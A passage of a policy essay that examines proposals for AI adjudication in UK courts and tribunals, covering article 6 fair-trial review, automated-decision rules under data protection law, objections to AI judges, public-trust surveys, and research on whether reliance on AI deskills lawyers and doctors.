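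Much also depends on which stage AI takes over. If AI replaced only the official who first decides a disability benefit claim, article 6 would be a small obstacle, because the First-tier Tribunal could still hear the claimant's evidence and decide the claim again. If AI replaced the tribunal, the claimant could normally appeal to the Upper Tribunal only on a point of law, and her case would be much more like Ms Tsfayo's.

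| What AI would decide | Human review available now | Whether that review would probably satisfy article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim for a disability benefit | A tribunal rehears the claim | Yes |
| A disability benefit appeal | The Upper Tribunal checks for legal error | Doubtful, if the tribunal has to decide whether to believe the claimant |
| A planning appeal | The High Court checks for legal error | Often, if the dispute is about policy and the AI procedure is fair |
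| A professional misconduct charge | The High Court hears an appeal | Only if the court re-examines the disputed facts |
| A defended small claim | A circuit judge considers whether the first decision was wrong | Doubtful, especially if the parties disagree about what happened |

### Lord Sales's thinking from 2019 to 2026

In his 2019 lecture on algorithms, Lord Sales said that machines might one day recognise hard cases and refer them to people, or decide them as well as human judges could. He added, "But we are not there yet." He worried that computer code applies a rule rigidly even when the result defeats the rule's purpose. Aristotle addressed the same weakness in written laws by letting whoever applied the law adjust it to the unusual case. Lord Sales thought this would be far harder to build into code.

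He also foresaw that government systems would make too many decisions for judges to review each one. He suggested that a dissatisfied person could ask for a more detailed second assessment, which he compared to an "advanced search option". He also suggested that courts could use test cases to deal with errors affecting many people. His proposed expert commission would examine the code on behalf of the courts and the public.

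By November 2025, Lord Sales was asking whether judicial review was suited to automated decisions at all. He told government lawyers that the judge in a judicial review does not normally consider the merits of the decision or hear oral evidence. The claimant usually cannot make the other side disclose its documents, and must start the case within three months. A claimant challenging an opaque system might need to see its code and pay an expert to explain it. He thought that courts should be more willing to extend the deadline, and that a public body might have to explain its system if there were signs of a wider problem.

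He told the same audience that a public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to automate a decision. If Parliament had left the decision to an official's discretion, using a system that the official did not oversee might be unlawful. He accepted that automation could be lawful if a person really oversaw it, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

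The model he suggested a year later does not require that person to take part in the decision. The human is instead a judge, who becomes involved only if the claimant asks for a review. This does not strictly contradict the 2025 lecture, which was mainly about officials' powers under existing Acts. Parliament could pass a new Act, and article 6 would help determine what that Act could allow. AI has also improved greatly since 2019.

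If "review by a human court" means judicial review, the 2026 model has all the weaknesses Lord Sales identified in 2025. Claimants would have to challenge an opaque decision through a procedure he thought would need considerable adaptation. His own analysis is therefore a good argument for giving them a full rehearing.

### A full rehearing or a check for legal error

Suppose an AI system refuses a disability benefit to the woman with arthritis because she wrote that she walks 150 metres to the shop. A judge checking for legal error would ask whether the system applied the right test and had evidence for its finding. If its written reasons stated the test correctly and cited her statement, she would probably lose, even if the judge suspected the system was wrong. At a rehearing, the judge could ask how she gets to the shop, learn that she stops three times and spends the afternoon in bed,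 and award her the benefit.

A judge who checks for legal error relies largely on the written reasons. This is a particularly serious problem with AI, because a language model's reasons may not be what produced its result. Lord Sales said in 2025 that courts should be careful with explanations given after the event, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the decision either. A rehearing also avoids this problem, because the judge starts again from the evidence and does not need to know how the system reached its result. She should form her own view before she reads the AI decision, or automation bias could undo much of the benefit.

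The disadvantage of complete rehearings is that they take longer, and the judges in the illustrative court had time for only half as many of them as shorter reviews. A sensible compromise would be to rehear the facts that the parties dispute and check the rest only for legal error. This fits the case law, under which a court must be able to re-examine the facts that are central to a person's case. But the compromise would save little time in claims like this one, where the only real issue is how far the claimant can walk.

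The choice also affects how anyone could tell whether the AI system was working. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Portugal's government argued in *Ramos* that its system functioned properly because the Supreme Court had upheld 53 of 61 disciplinary decisions over about six years. But a court that does not re-examine the facts will leave factual mistakes in place, so it could uphold most decisions even if many were wrong. If the Ministry of Justice reported that judges had overturned only 13% of AI decisions, the public would need to know what kind of review the judges did.

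### Data protection law and automated decisions

Some people have a right to human involvement whether or not they go to court. Before 2025, UK data protection law generally prohibited solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation could make such a decision only if a contract required it, the law authorised it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule with articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the main data protection regulation.

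In his Singapore lecture, Lord Sales explained that the prohibition now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other personal data, an organisation can automate decisions if it provides the article 22C safeguards, such as human intervention. Before the Act passed, Summers criticised the bill for weakening what he called an "imperfect backstop" against full automation.

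The change matters less for disability benefits than for parking penalties. A disability claim depends on medical evidence, so the stricter rule still applies. Without the claimant's explicit consent, a department would need legal authority and a substantial public interest. A parking authority could usually rely on the looser rule. These articles cover only the data of individuals, so they would not protect a company if a council's AI system refused its planning application.

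The rules apply when a decision is made without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation should not be able to avoid them by having an official sign an AI refusal without reading it. But the human intervention comes from the organisation that made the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, could provide it by asking one of its own staff to review the decision. That would not satisfy article 6 unless the claimant could also go to an independent court or tribunal.

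These articles probably apply to courts, but they would be hard to enforce. Data protection law covers courts, and its exemption for judicial proceedings removes several rights, such as the right to see one's own data, but does not list the protections against automated decisions among them. However, the data protection regulator cannot supervise a court acting in its judicial capacity. When Lord Sales gave the lecture, no UK court had interpreted the new articles. Any Act introducing AI adjudication should therefore specify whether the articles apply to it.

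The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) noted that no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by public bodies and that it is uncertain whether judicial review can provide enough oversight. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has added a project on the subject to its programme, according to Local Government Lawyer.

### People who do not ask for a review

A right to review protects only people who use it, and many may not. In the years before the recent surge, people who claimed Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, appealed against fewer than one in ten initial decisions, though many of those who did not appeal had received what they asked for or had no case.

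The 67% success rate at PIP hearings is not an error rate for all decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It also doesn't show how many mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose an AI system refuses 5,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of these claimants appeal and 67% of the appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 335 mistakes and 665 remain. If chatbots then lead twice as many people to appeal, the tribunal corrects 500 mistakes even if the success rate falls to 50%.

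Something like this may already be happening. If AI is behind part of the recent surge in benefit appeals, it is making review a better safeguard but also a more expensive one, and the safeguard becomes less useful as the queue grows. In mid-2026 an average appeal was taking 37 weeks. The woman with arthritis would go without about £1,110 over that time, though she would normally receive the arrears if she won.

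The procedure can also discourage people. A PIP claimant must normally ask the department to reconsider its decision before she can appeal to the tribunal, so she has to object twice to get an independent hearing. The more detailed second assessment that Lord Sales suggested in 2019 could have the same effect, because he expected the form to take much longer to fill in. People with poor health, poor English or little confidence would be the most likely to give up.

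An AI system's first decision should include instructions for getting a human rehearing. The claimant should be able to request one on paper and without giving reasons. In *Xavier Lucas v France* (2022), the Strasbourg court found a breach of article 6 after the French courts insisted on electronic filing, even though the online form would have made the applicant's lawyer use the wrong legal terms.

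Even a right of review that is easy to use can leave a general error uncorrected. Australia's Robodebt programme used automation to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits, wrongly assuming that they had earned their income evenly over the year. Tribunal members rejected the method in individual cases from 2017, but the government kept using it on everyone else until late 2019. As Lord Sales noted in Singapore, the government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people.

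English judges could also struggle to deal with an error of this kind. In a 2021 judgment that Lord Sales wrote with Lord Burnett, the Supreme Court refused to assess a government policy by asking whether it created an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because courts are poorly equipped for statistical exercises. A claimant could therefore have trouble challenging an AI system just by showing that it was wrong in 5% of cases. In 2025, Lord Sales suggested that courts could group similar cases and give a public body time to correct a generally effective system instead of making the body scrap it.

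Parliament could go further and require the department to reopen every case that an error might have affected, whether or not the person had asked. This would be much easier with AI than with human officials, because the department could run the corrected system on thousands of stored files. But rerunning the system would find only mistakes that were visible in those files. If the woman with arthritis never mentioned that she stops three times on the way to the shop, the corrected system would refuse her again.

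## Whether judging must be done by a human

Many people would object to an AI system deciding small cases even if it were as accurate as judges and anyone who disliked the result could have a full rehearing. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told a conference in November 2025 that one question was "what we might lose" if machines decided cases, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British minister wants debate on AI judgments*. Critics of AI judges mostly fear losing empathy, independence from government and suppliers, a person who answers for the decision, and the public's trust.

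### Reactions to Lord Sales's speech

Lord Sales's speech drew very little published comment in the two weeks after he gave it. Hilborne's article of 24 November appears to be the only detailed account. Neither the Law Society, for solicitors, nor the Bar Council, for barristers, seems to have responded by early December, and no other judge or legal commentator appears to have published a reply. This may be partly because he was speaking at a law firm's conference, and partly because the article's headline and most of its text are about training lawyers, and it reports his remarks on AI judges only near the end.

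The main objections therefore predate Lord Sales's speech. Lord Reed spoke in February 2026, and Lord Sumption and Dame Victoria Sharp in June. The Law Society had also warned before the speech that AI systems able to carry out tasks by themselves were outpacing the justice system's safeguards, according to Family Law's *Law Society warns agentic AI is outpacing justice system safeguards*.

Before Lord Sales made his proposal, UK judges in a focus group described by Burges Salmon had suggested that AI could fully resolve some types of small case. The same judges thought AI was not yet reliable enough for legal information. The focus group does not show how common these views are among judges.

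### Empathy

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, argued in *The Daily Telegraph* that AI should never replace human judges. His reason was that judging requires empathy with people, including "their failings and their follies", and AI has none. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he was happy for AI to help judges work through the vast quantities of material in a fraud case. But he thought a judge's work could not be reduced to "mere analytical logic", because impressions and moral and emotional responses matter too.

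The first premise could mean that a judge needs empathy to reach the right result. If so, the objection is about accuracy, and researchers can test it. Katz and Zamir's experiments support Lord Sumption for now, because the models they tested were poor at balancing a rule against justice, but later models may do better. Alternatively, he could mean that empathy matters even when it makes no difference to the result. No improvement in AI would answer that objection, but it is harder to defend when a judge decides a case on paper, because the loser receives a letter and never learns what the judge felt.

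The best reply is that empathy can also mislead judges. In Posner and Saran's experiment, a sympathetic portrayal of a war crimes defendant influenced the judges, though legally it should not have. People also tend to empathise more with those who resemble them. The judicial oath requires judges to do right to everyone "without fear or favour, affection or ill will", which is partly a promise not to decide cases by sympathy. Sir Geoffrey Vos has asked whether people would rather have AI than a "grumpy old judge", or a vibrant young one, "whose idiosyncrasies we cannot predict, and only the Court of Appeal can correct" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*).

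Deciding an ordinary parking appeal does not require empathy. If a driver says that a tree hid the sign, the adjudicator has to decide whether it did, and feeling sorry for her would not help. In the case of the driver whose passenger had an asthma attack, the adjudicator must also understand what a reasonable person does in an emergency, but could understand this without sharing her fear.

Empathy matters much more when a tenant is about to lose her home. A judge who has to order her out can still give her up to six weeks to leave, instead of two, if leaving sooner would cause exceptional hardship. A judge who can imagine what a sudden move would do to the tenant's children is more likely to ask about them, and the tenant may not have known they were relevant.

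Professor Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of the legal profession, thinks lawyers are wrong to expect the need for human judgement to protect them from AI, Rose (2026) reported in *Susskind*. The comparison with judges is imperfect, because a client can choose to pay for a human lawyer, while a party to a court case cannot normally choose who decides it. Still, Lord Sumption's argument is a good reason to keep human judges for cases about hardship, though it only weakly supports requiring one for every parking penalty.

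### Independence from government and suppliers

In June 2026, shortly before she retired, Sharp gave a lecture on judicial independence that explained how language models work. According to Sharp (2026), in *Without Fear or Favour*, they do not reason as lawyers or judges do. The process she described has roughly five stages:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its "embedding".
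2. The model uses a technique known as self-attention to weigh how strongly each token relates to the others around it.
3. From patterns it learned in an immense amount of text, the model predicts which token is likely to come next. It repeats this until the answer is complete.
4. The developer adjusts the model with further training, some of which uses people's ratings to make well-rated answers more likely.
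5. Standing instructions, search tools and safety filters shape the output when somebody uses the model.

Sharp concluded that the output can be beguilingly fluent but false: "Fluency is not truth and coherence is not judgment." Her description is accurate, but it doesn't mean that a language model must decide badly. Models that work this way had perfect scores when Posner and Saran asked them which state's law governed a car accident. The description better supports her argument about independence, because at nearly every stage someone other than a judge makes choices that could affect who wins.

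The first premise of that argument is that a court must be free from the influence of the government and of anyone else with an interest in the result. The second is that whoever builds, buys or updates an AI system can influence its decisions, even without acting dishonestly and perhaps in ways the court cannot detect. Sharp warned that a model designed for speed and settlement might give too little weight to a public hearing, and that one bought by the government "may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities". She feared "system capture", a gradual drift in which courts first standardise their prompts and summaries, then their risk scores, and eventually their decisions.

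Suppose a supplier updates a system that decides benefit appeals, and the claimants' success rate falls from 60% to 58%. No claimant could detect this from her own case, but across 40,000 appeals, 800 more people would lose. The government would save money, even though it hadn't asked for the change.

A government could influence an AI system more easily than a judge. A department that disliked the system's decisions could quickly replace it. Senior judges have held office during good behaviour since the Act of Settlement of 1701, and only the two Houses of Parliament acting together can have one removed. Foreign companies are also a concern. According to Botsford, Lord Reed said that the technology is difficult to regulate because a small number of companies, all in one country, own it.

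The best reply is that independence depends on who controls the system, and judges could control it. Sharp's lecture contains a useful model, although she did not propose it for AI. The Sentencing Council, an independent body that Parliament created, standardises criminal sentences through guidelines. It publishes drafts, consults the public and monitors how courts use the final guidelines. Judges must follow them unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. A similar body could choose the AI system, publish its instructions and test results, and refuse any update until the new version had passed the same tests.

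Malcolm Fowler, a retired criminal advocate, sits on an ethics panel that examines the use of algorithms in policing in the West Midlands. In a comment on *Intelligence v Independence*, Joshua Rozenberg's article about the lecture, he recommended such panels, with members from several disciplines, for the whole justice system. They would assess each new use of AI before it affected the public.

Human courts are not financially independent either. Sharp noted that the Ministry of Justice's funding for HMCTS was 21% lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11. Councils pay for England's parking tribunals through a charge on the penalties they issue, yet the adjudicators are independent because councils cannot tell them what to decide. An AI system in the same tribunal would need equivalent protection. Drivers would have good reason to distrust a system supplied by one of the councils, however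 accurate it was.

Sharp said it would be irresponsible for courts not to use AI for tasks such as transcription and scheduling hearings, but that the danger arose when AI became a substitute for public investment. Her argument is strongest against AI decisions on welfare, where the government is a party to every case. It is weaker against AI decisions in disputes between landlords and tenants, provided that judges control the system. They would need technical staff to do that, and the ministry would fund those staff.

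### Someone who answers for the decision

A person who loses her money or her home in court can reasonably expect somebody to take responsibility for the decision. An AI system can produce reasons, but nobody can discipline it, and it has no reputation or career to lose. On this argument, even a correct AI decision would leave her without anyone who takes responsibility for it.

Whether judging must be done by a human depends largely on what it means for a judge to be accountable. Sharp listed open hearings, public reasons, appeals, ethical rules, disciplinary procedures and public scrutiny as forms of accountability. She distinguished these from control, because a judge must explain a decision but need not answer politically or personally for its result. Losing parties generally cannot sue a judge for getting a case wrong. A US federal court upheld this immunity even for a judge who had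 allegedly left an entire ruling to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

The losing party therefore receives less from a human judge than the objection suggests. They get an explanation, a chance to appeal, and the knowledge that serious misconduct could end the judge's career. An AI system's decisions could also come with reasons and a right of appeal. Only the threat of discipline requires a person, and that person could be a named judge who was responsible for the system, published its error rate and could suspend it.

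Making a judge responsible for an AI system's decisions would not fully replace having a judge decide each case. A judge who has heard a dispute over a tenant's £400 deposit can say why she disbelieved the tenant. If she were instead responsible for 50,000 AI decisions, she could explain how the system works and how often it fails, but she would not have weighed the tenant's evidence herself. If the tenant wanted a judge to weigh it, a judge would have to rehear the case.

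Losing parties can object strongly if someone other than the appointed decision-maker did the thinking, even if that person was a lawyer. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls a South African arbitration from 1999, when he was a trainee. He wrote the first draft of the award from the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then edited it substantially. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's detailed bill and was furious. It asked the courts to overturn the award, arguing that the arbitrator had delegated his decision.

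The company lost in South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal. The court held that the parties had agreed to let the assistant do substantive work, which could include a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. So people can resent hidden delegation whether a machine or a trainee does the work. But courts can allow delegation if the parties agree and someone responsible directs it. AI adjudication as Lord Sales described it goes further, because no human would direct the individual decision.

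Vos would not let AI make final decisions. In a 2026 speech to judges, he emphasised that judicial decisions differ from those of other bodies (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*). Someone who disagrees with a department's decision can go to court, but a final judgment is the last chance to assert a right. Lord Sales's specialist-field model is compatible with his position because a human court makes the final decision if anyone asks for one, though the AI system's decision is final in practice if nobody does.

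A parking appeal would probably have enough accountability if a named person were in charge of the system and the driver could ask for a human to rehear the case. A driver who loses £70 mainly needs to know why, and how to challenge the decision. For an eviction, it would be better for the person accountable for the decision to make it themselves, because the tenant could lose her home before a rehearing.

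### Public trust

Lord Reed asked students whether they would trust the legal process if AI had decided against them in a dispute over a child. "I suspect you wouldn't," he said. Lord Sumption similarly argued that people are less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine. The concern is that courts depend on losers accepting defeat, and because fewer would accept it from an AI judge, more people might ignore court orders or turn against the courts altogether.

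Unlike the other objections, this one depends on how people feel, which could change. Lawyers Weekly's *Work with the grain* reports that Vos expects litigants to gain confidence as machine decisions prove reliable, and that he says critics ignore how rapidly language models are improving. He has also pointed out that AI already decides matters such as the amount of a pension or benefit, and that people generally do not object (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many people do not know how a department reached its decision, and those who dislike the result can still take it to a human tribunal.

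Lord Reed chose hard examples. Besides the child, he mentioned the case in which the Supreme Court took 87 pages to decide what the word "woman" meant in equality law, and said it had "no mathematical solution". Few people would give such a case to AI, and neither example is much evidence of whether people would trust an AI ruling on a parking penalty. In an earlier speech he was more open, saying that the technology was "improving all the time" and that the more interesting question was whether, as a matter of principle, AI should decide cases. He also wanted litigants to feel that the court had heard and respected them, according to Legal Futures.

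A long delay can be disrespectful too. Suppose the tenant can have a machine ruling today or a human one in two years. On the earlier assumptions about her £400 claim, the machine's ruling would be worth £340 on average. The judge's would be worth £380, less £240 in interest during the delay, which leaves £140. While she waits, she might also lose her photographs or forget exactly what the landlord said. Making her wait for the sake of her dignity would be hard to justify. The machine ruling is the more respectful choice here, as long as the system gives her a real chance to put her side and she can still ask for a judge.

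Lord Reed's example is different. Two years is a very long time in a child's life, and the parent who has the child in the meantime gains an advantage because courts are reluctant to disturb a settled home. But if a machine decides against a parent after an hour, that parent could feel for years that nobody had listened. It would be better to give these cases priority so that a human judge decides them soon.

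Few litigants face exactly this choice, since the median small claim takes 41 weeks to reach trial. Delay also has causes other than a shortage of judges. Canadian Lawyer reported that Vos has criticised the courts' "outdated analogue processes and procedures". Modernising them would shorten the wait without giving any decisions to AI.

Having human judges does not guarantee public trust. Gallup's 2025 data show that confidence in the courts is declining in Britain, where humans make almost all court decisions. The decline could be a reason either to try something new or to avoid risking the trust that remains.

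### What surveys say about AI in the courts

The most relevant UK surveys cover AI in general, AI in public services, AI lawyers or the use of court records, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about AI judges. Nesta, an innovation charity, commissioned a poll of more than 2,000 adults on AI in public services (Think Digital Partners, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, 2025). In December 2025, YouGov asked UK adults how much they trusted AI. Robin AI, which sells legal software, surveyed 4,152 people in the UK and the United States about AI lawyers (Today's Conveyancer, *Public remain suspicious of AI in law*). Digital Journal reported some of the UK results. Another survey, possibly from before 2025, covered the use of court records (Legal Futures, *Public uncomfortable with tech firms' use of court data*).

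| What people were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Using court data "to help judges make decisions" | 59% comfortable | Legal Futures |
| AI handling paper-based legal matters | About half would trust it | Today's Conveyancer |
| The public sector using AI responsibly | 40% trust it to do so | Think Digital Partners |
| An AI lawyer in court, under human supervision | About one in three would accept it | Digital Journal |
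| AI making decisions or taking actions | 18% trust it | YouGov |

People seem much more willing to let technology help a professional than to let it decide. The gap between 59% and 18% probably exaggerates the difference, because the first question was about data, not necessarily AI, and the second covered every kind of decision. But other results fit this pattern. In YouGov's survey, 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without their approval, and almost everyone in Robin AI's survey wanted a human to represent them in court. Robin AI sells tools that assist lawyers, so it benefits from the finding that people want AI and lawyers together.

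None of these results compares minor disputes with criminal trials. Nesta's poll comes closest. It found that 38% of people were comfortable with AI in the National Health Service and 28% in policing, a gap too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Only 29% were comfortable with AI in social care, where punishment is not the issue, so the gap might not reflect caution about the state's power to punish. Across the public sector, 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used, while 29% wanted widespread adoption.

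In an older experiment specifically about AI judges, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people considered a human judge fairer than an AI one. Giving the litigant a hearing before the AI judge narrowed the gap, as did making its decisions easier to understand. The preference for humans seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that an AI judge would understand the litigant's perspective. That favours Vos's prediction over Lord Sumption's, because a court can demonstrate that an AI judge is accurate. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and its participants judged imaginary cases in which they had no stake.

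A better survey would ask the same people about a parking penalty, a tenant's deposit, a dispute over a child and a criminal trial. For each, it would ask separately about AI that advises a judge and AI that decides the case. It could also tell half the respondents that they had lost their case, since Lord Reed's and Lord Sumption's warnings are about how losers react.

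## Whether relying on AI stops lawyers learning to judge

Lord Sales would keep humans in charge of AI decisions, as most people seem to want, but this works only if those humans can recognise a bad decision. He fears that AI is taking away the work through which lawyers and judges learn to recognise one. Most of the research on whether this happens comes from medicine, programming and education, though there is now a little from law.

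### The deskilling argument

The argument that Hilborne reported has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Junior lawyers acquire professional judgment by doing apparently mundane work. They read 50 cases and gradually sense which ones matter. They draft notes that a senior lawyer pulls apart. They carry out disclosure (exchanging documents with the other side) and learn how untidily facts emerge.
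2. AI is taking over that work.
3. Checking what AI produces requires the judgment that the work used to build.
4. A legal system that insists on human checks while removing the training for them is therefore "not a sustainable model".

The argument also holds only if nothing else replaces the lost training. Lord Sales doubts that law firms will replace it unprompted. He said a firm that cuts out expensive junior work may become more productive this year while "quietly failing to generate and develop its own human capital" for the next ten years. A firm that pays to train a lawyer also risks losing them to a rival that did not.

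He applied the argument to judges too. If machines increasingly do their research, analysis and writing, he said, their "critical faculties will atrophy".

Deskilling could mean that an experienced judge loses a skill she no longer uses, or that a trainee never learns it. The judge still knows what good work looks like and could probably recover the skill with practice, but the trainee may not know what she hasn't learned. Evidence about one effect is therefore weak evidence about the other.

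### Experts who get used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. AI can help by highlighting suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that the doctors later did without it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

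AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres began using AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also questioned whether a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because a centre with an unusually good first period will tend to do less well in the next.

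Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accepted the finding but called it "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the job. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

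A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, which was not a significant change. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

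Experts may therefore lose skill in this way, but this is unproven. Judging is also a different kind of task, because a judge can reread a document, while a doctor has seconds to notice a polyp in a moving picture. The closest parallel is a judge who has relied on AI summaries for a year and then has to find the one email in a long file that contradicts everything else. No comparable study of judges appears to exist.

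Keeping a skill may not be enough for good supervision either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the research on AI in diagnosis and found one randomised trial of open-ended reasoning. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The doctors had medical judgment but gained little from a tool that was usually right. Lord Sales's third premise, that checking requires judgment, is probably correct, but checking evidently requires something more.

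### Novices who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop novices learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

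The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. They were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and explain why. This is the programming skill closest to checking an AI decision. The programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

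Quiz scores varied with what people asked the assistant to do. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more able ones may have preferred to ask questions.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found a similar effect among roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). A second version of the tool, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, largely avoided the harm.

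People may also become less willing to struggle with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The people who had used it did worse on the next problems and gave up more readily.

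Managers could easily overlook such a loss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people scored higher with AI than they later did alone. A law firm that assesses a trainee by her AI-assisted drafts could likewise overestimate how well she would work without AI.

But AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, when tested without AI both times. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

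The two groups had different incentives. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn, and paid them partly based on performance. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. A trainee solicitor who has to send a partner a note by five o'clock is closer to the programmers' position.

### Law students and patent lawyers

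The most relevant experiment for lawyers produced the opposite of what its designers expected. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), four professors at the University of Minnesota tested about 100 law students in their second or third year. The students worked through four tasks about an unfamiliar area of property law:

1. They had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo that combined them into a single statement of the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
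2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise their advice, this time all with AI.

The students who used AI in the first task wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They did no worse on the multiple-choice questions, and they gave better advice in the third task. One of the professors, Daniel Schwarcz, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage in the third task disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI had helped the students understand the law, and that they used this understanding in the later work.

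The AI group might also have given better advice because they had better notes, even if they understood no more than the others. Students could consult their first memo while they wrote their advice, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account that quotes the paper at length. The multiple-choice test is a cleaner measure of understanding because nobody had notes, and on that test the AI group was merely no worse. It had only six questions, so it could easily have missed a small loss of understanding.

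In the last task, AI tended to improve weak drafts and make strong ones worse. Schwarcz suspected that tired students had let AI blur wording they had chosen carefully. Inconsistent marking could explain part of the pattern, since a draft that got a high mark by luck will tend to get a lower one the second time. The researchers could not check this because every student used AI, so there was no comparison group.

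Experience also seems to affect what lawyers learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues (2026) gave patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and then tested them without it. The senior lawyers improved, but the junior ones did not. Perhaps only the senior lawyers could see why an AI draft was better than their own. The junior lawyers did not get worse, however, so this is not evidence of deskilling.

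Results from other fields are a reasonable guide to short-term learning in law, since *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences between disciplines. But they are a poor guide to professional judgment, because that takes years to develop and none of these experiments followed anybody for that long. Schwarcz said there were still no data on long-term skills. Law also gives slower feedback than programming or mathematics. Bad code fails within seconds, but a trainee lawyer may not learn that her argument was weak until a judge rejects it a year later, and she may have left the case by then.

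### Which junior tasks teach judgment

In each of Lord Sales's examples, the junior lawyer has to make a choice, such as which case to rely on, and then finds out whether it was a good one. Work without a real choice, or without any feedback, probably teaches much less, however many hours it takes.

| Task | What a junior lawyer can learn | What AI could take over with little loss |
|---|---|---|
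| Reading cases | Why a few cases matter and most do not | Finding the cases and checking the citations |
| Drafting a note | How an argument fails when somebody criticises it | Formatting and proofreading |
| Disclosure | How to piece together events from messy documents | Removing duplicates and sorting routine emails |
| Preparing files for a hearing | Very little | Nearly all of it |

A task that starts as training can turn into drudgery. The first few hundred emails in a disclosure exercise may teach a trainee how people in a business talk, but the next 20,000 will add little. Juniors do learn a good deal by accident, and nobody knows in advance which email will be instructive, but this is an expensive way to teach, and clients have usually paid for it.

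Disclosure has been partly automated for a decade. In 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, the High Court approved the use of software that learned from lawyers' decisions about a sample of documents and then sorted about three million others. Nobody appears to have tested whether lawyers who trained after that change are noticeably worse at handling facts, as they should be if reading every document is essential to judgment.

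The Minnesota experiment supports letting AI help with part of the reading. But it did not test the skill Lord Sales described, working out which of 50 cases matter, because the professors had already chosen the students' five sources.

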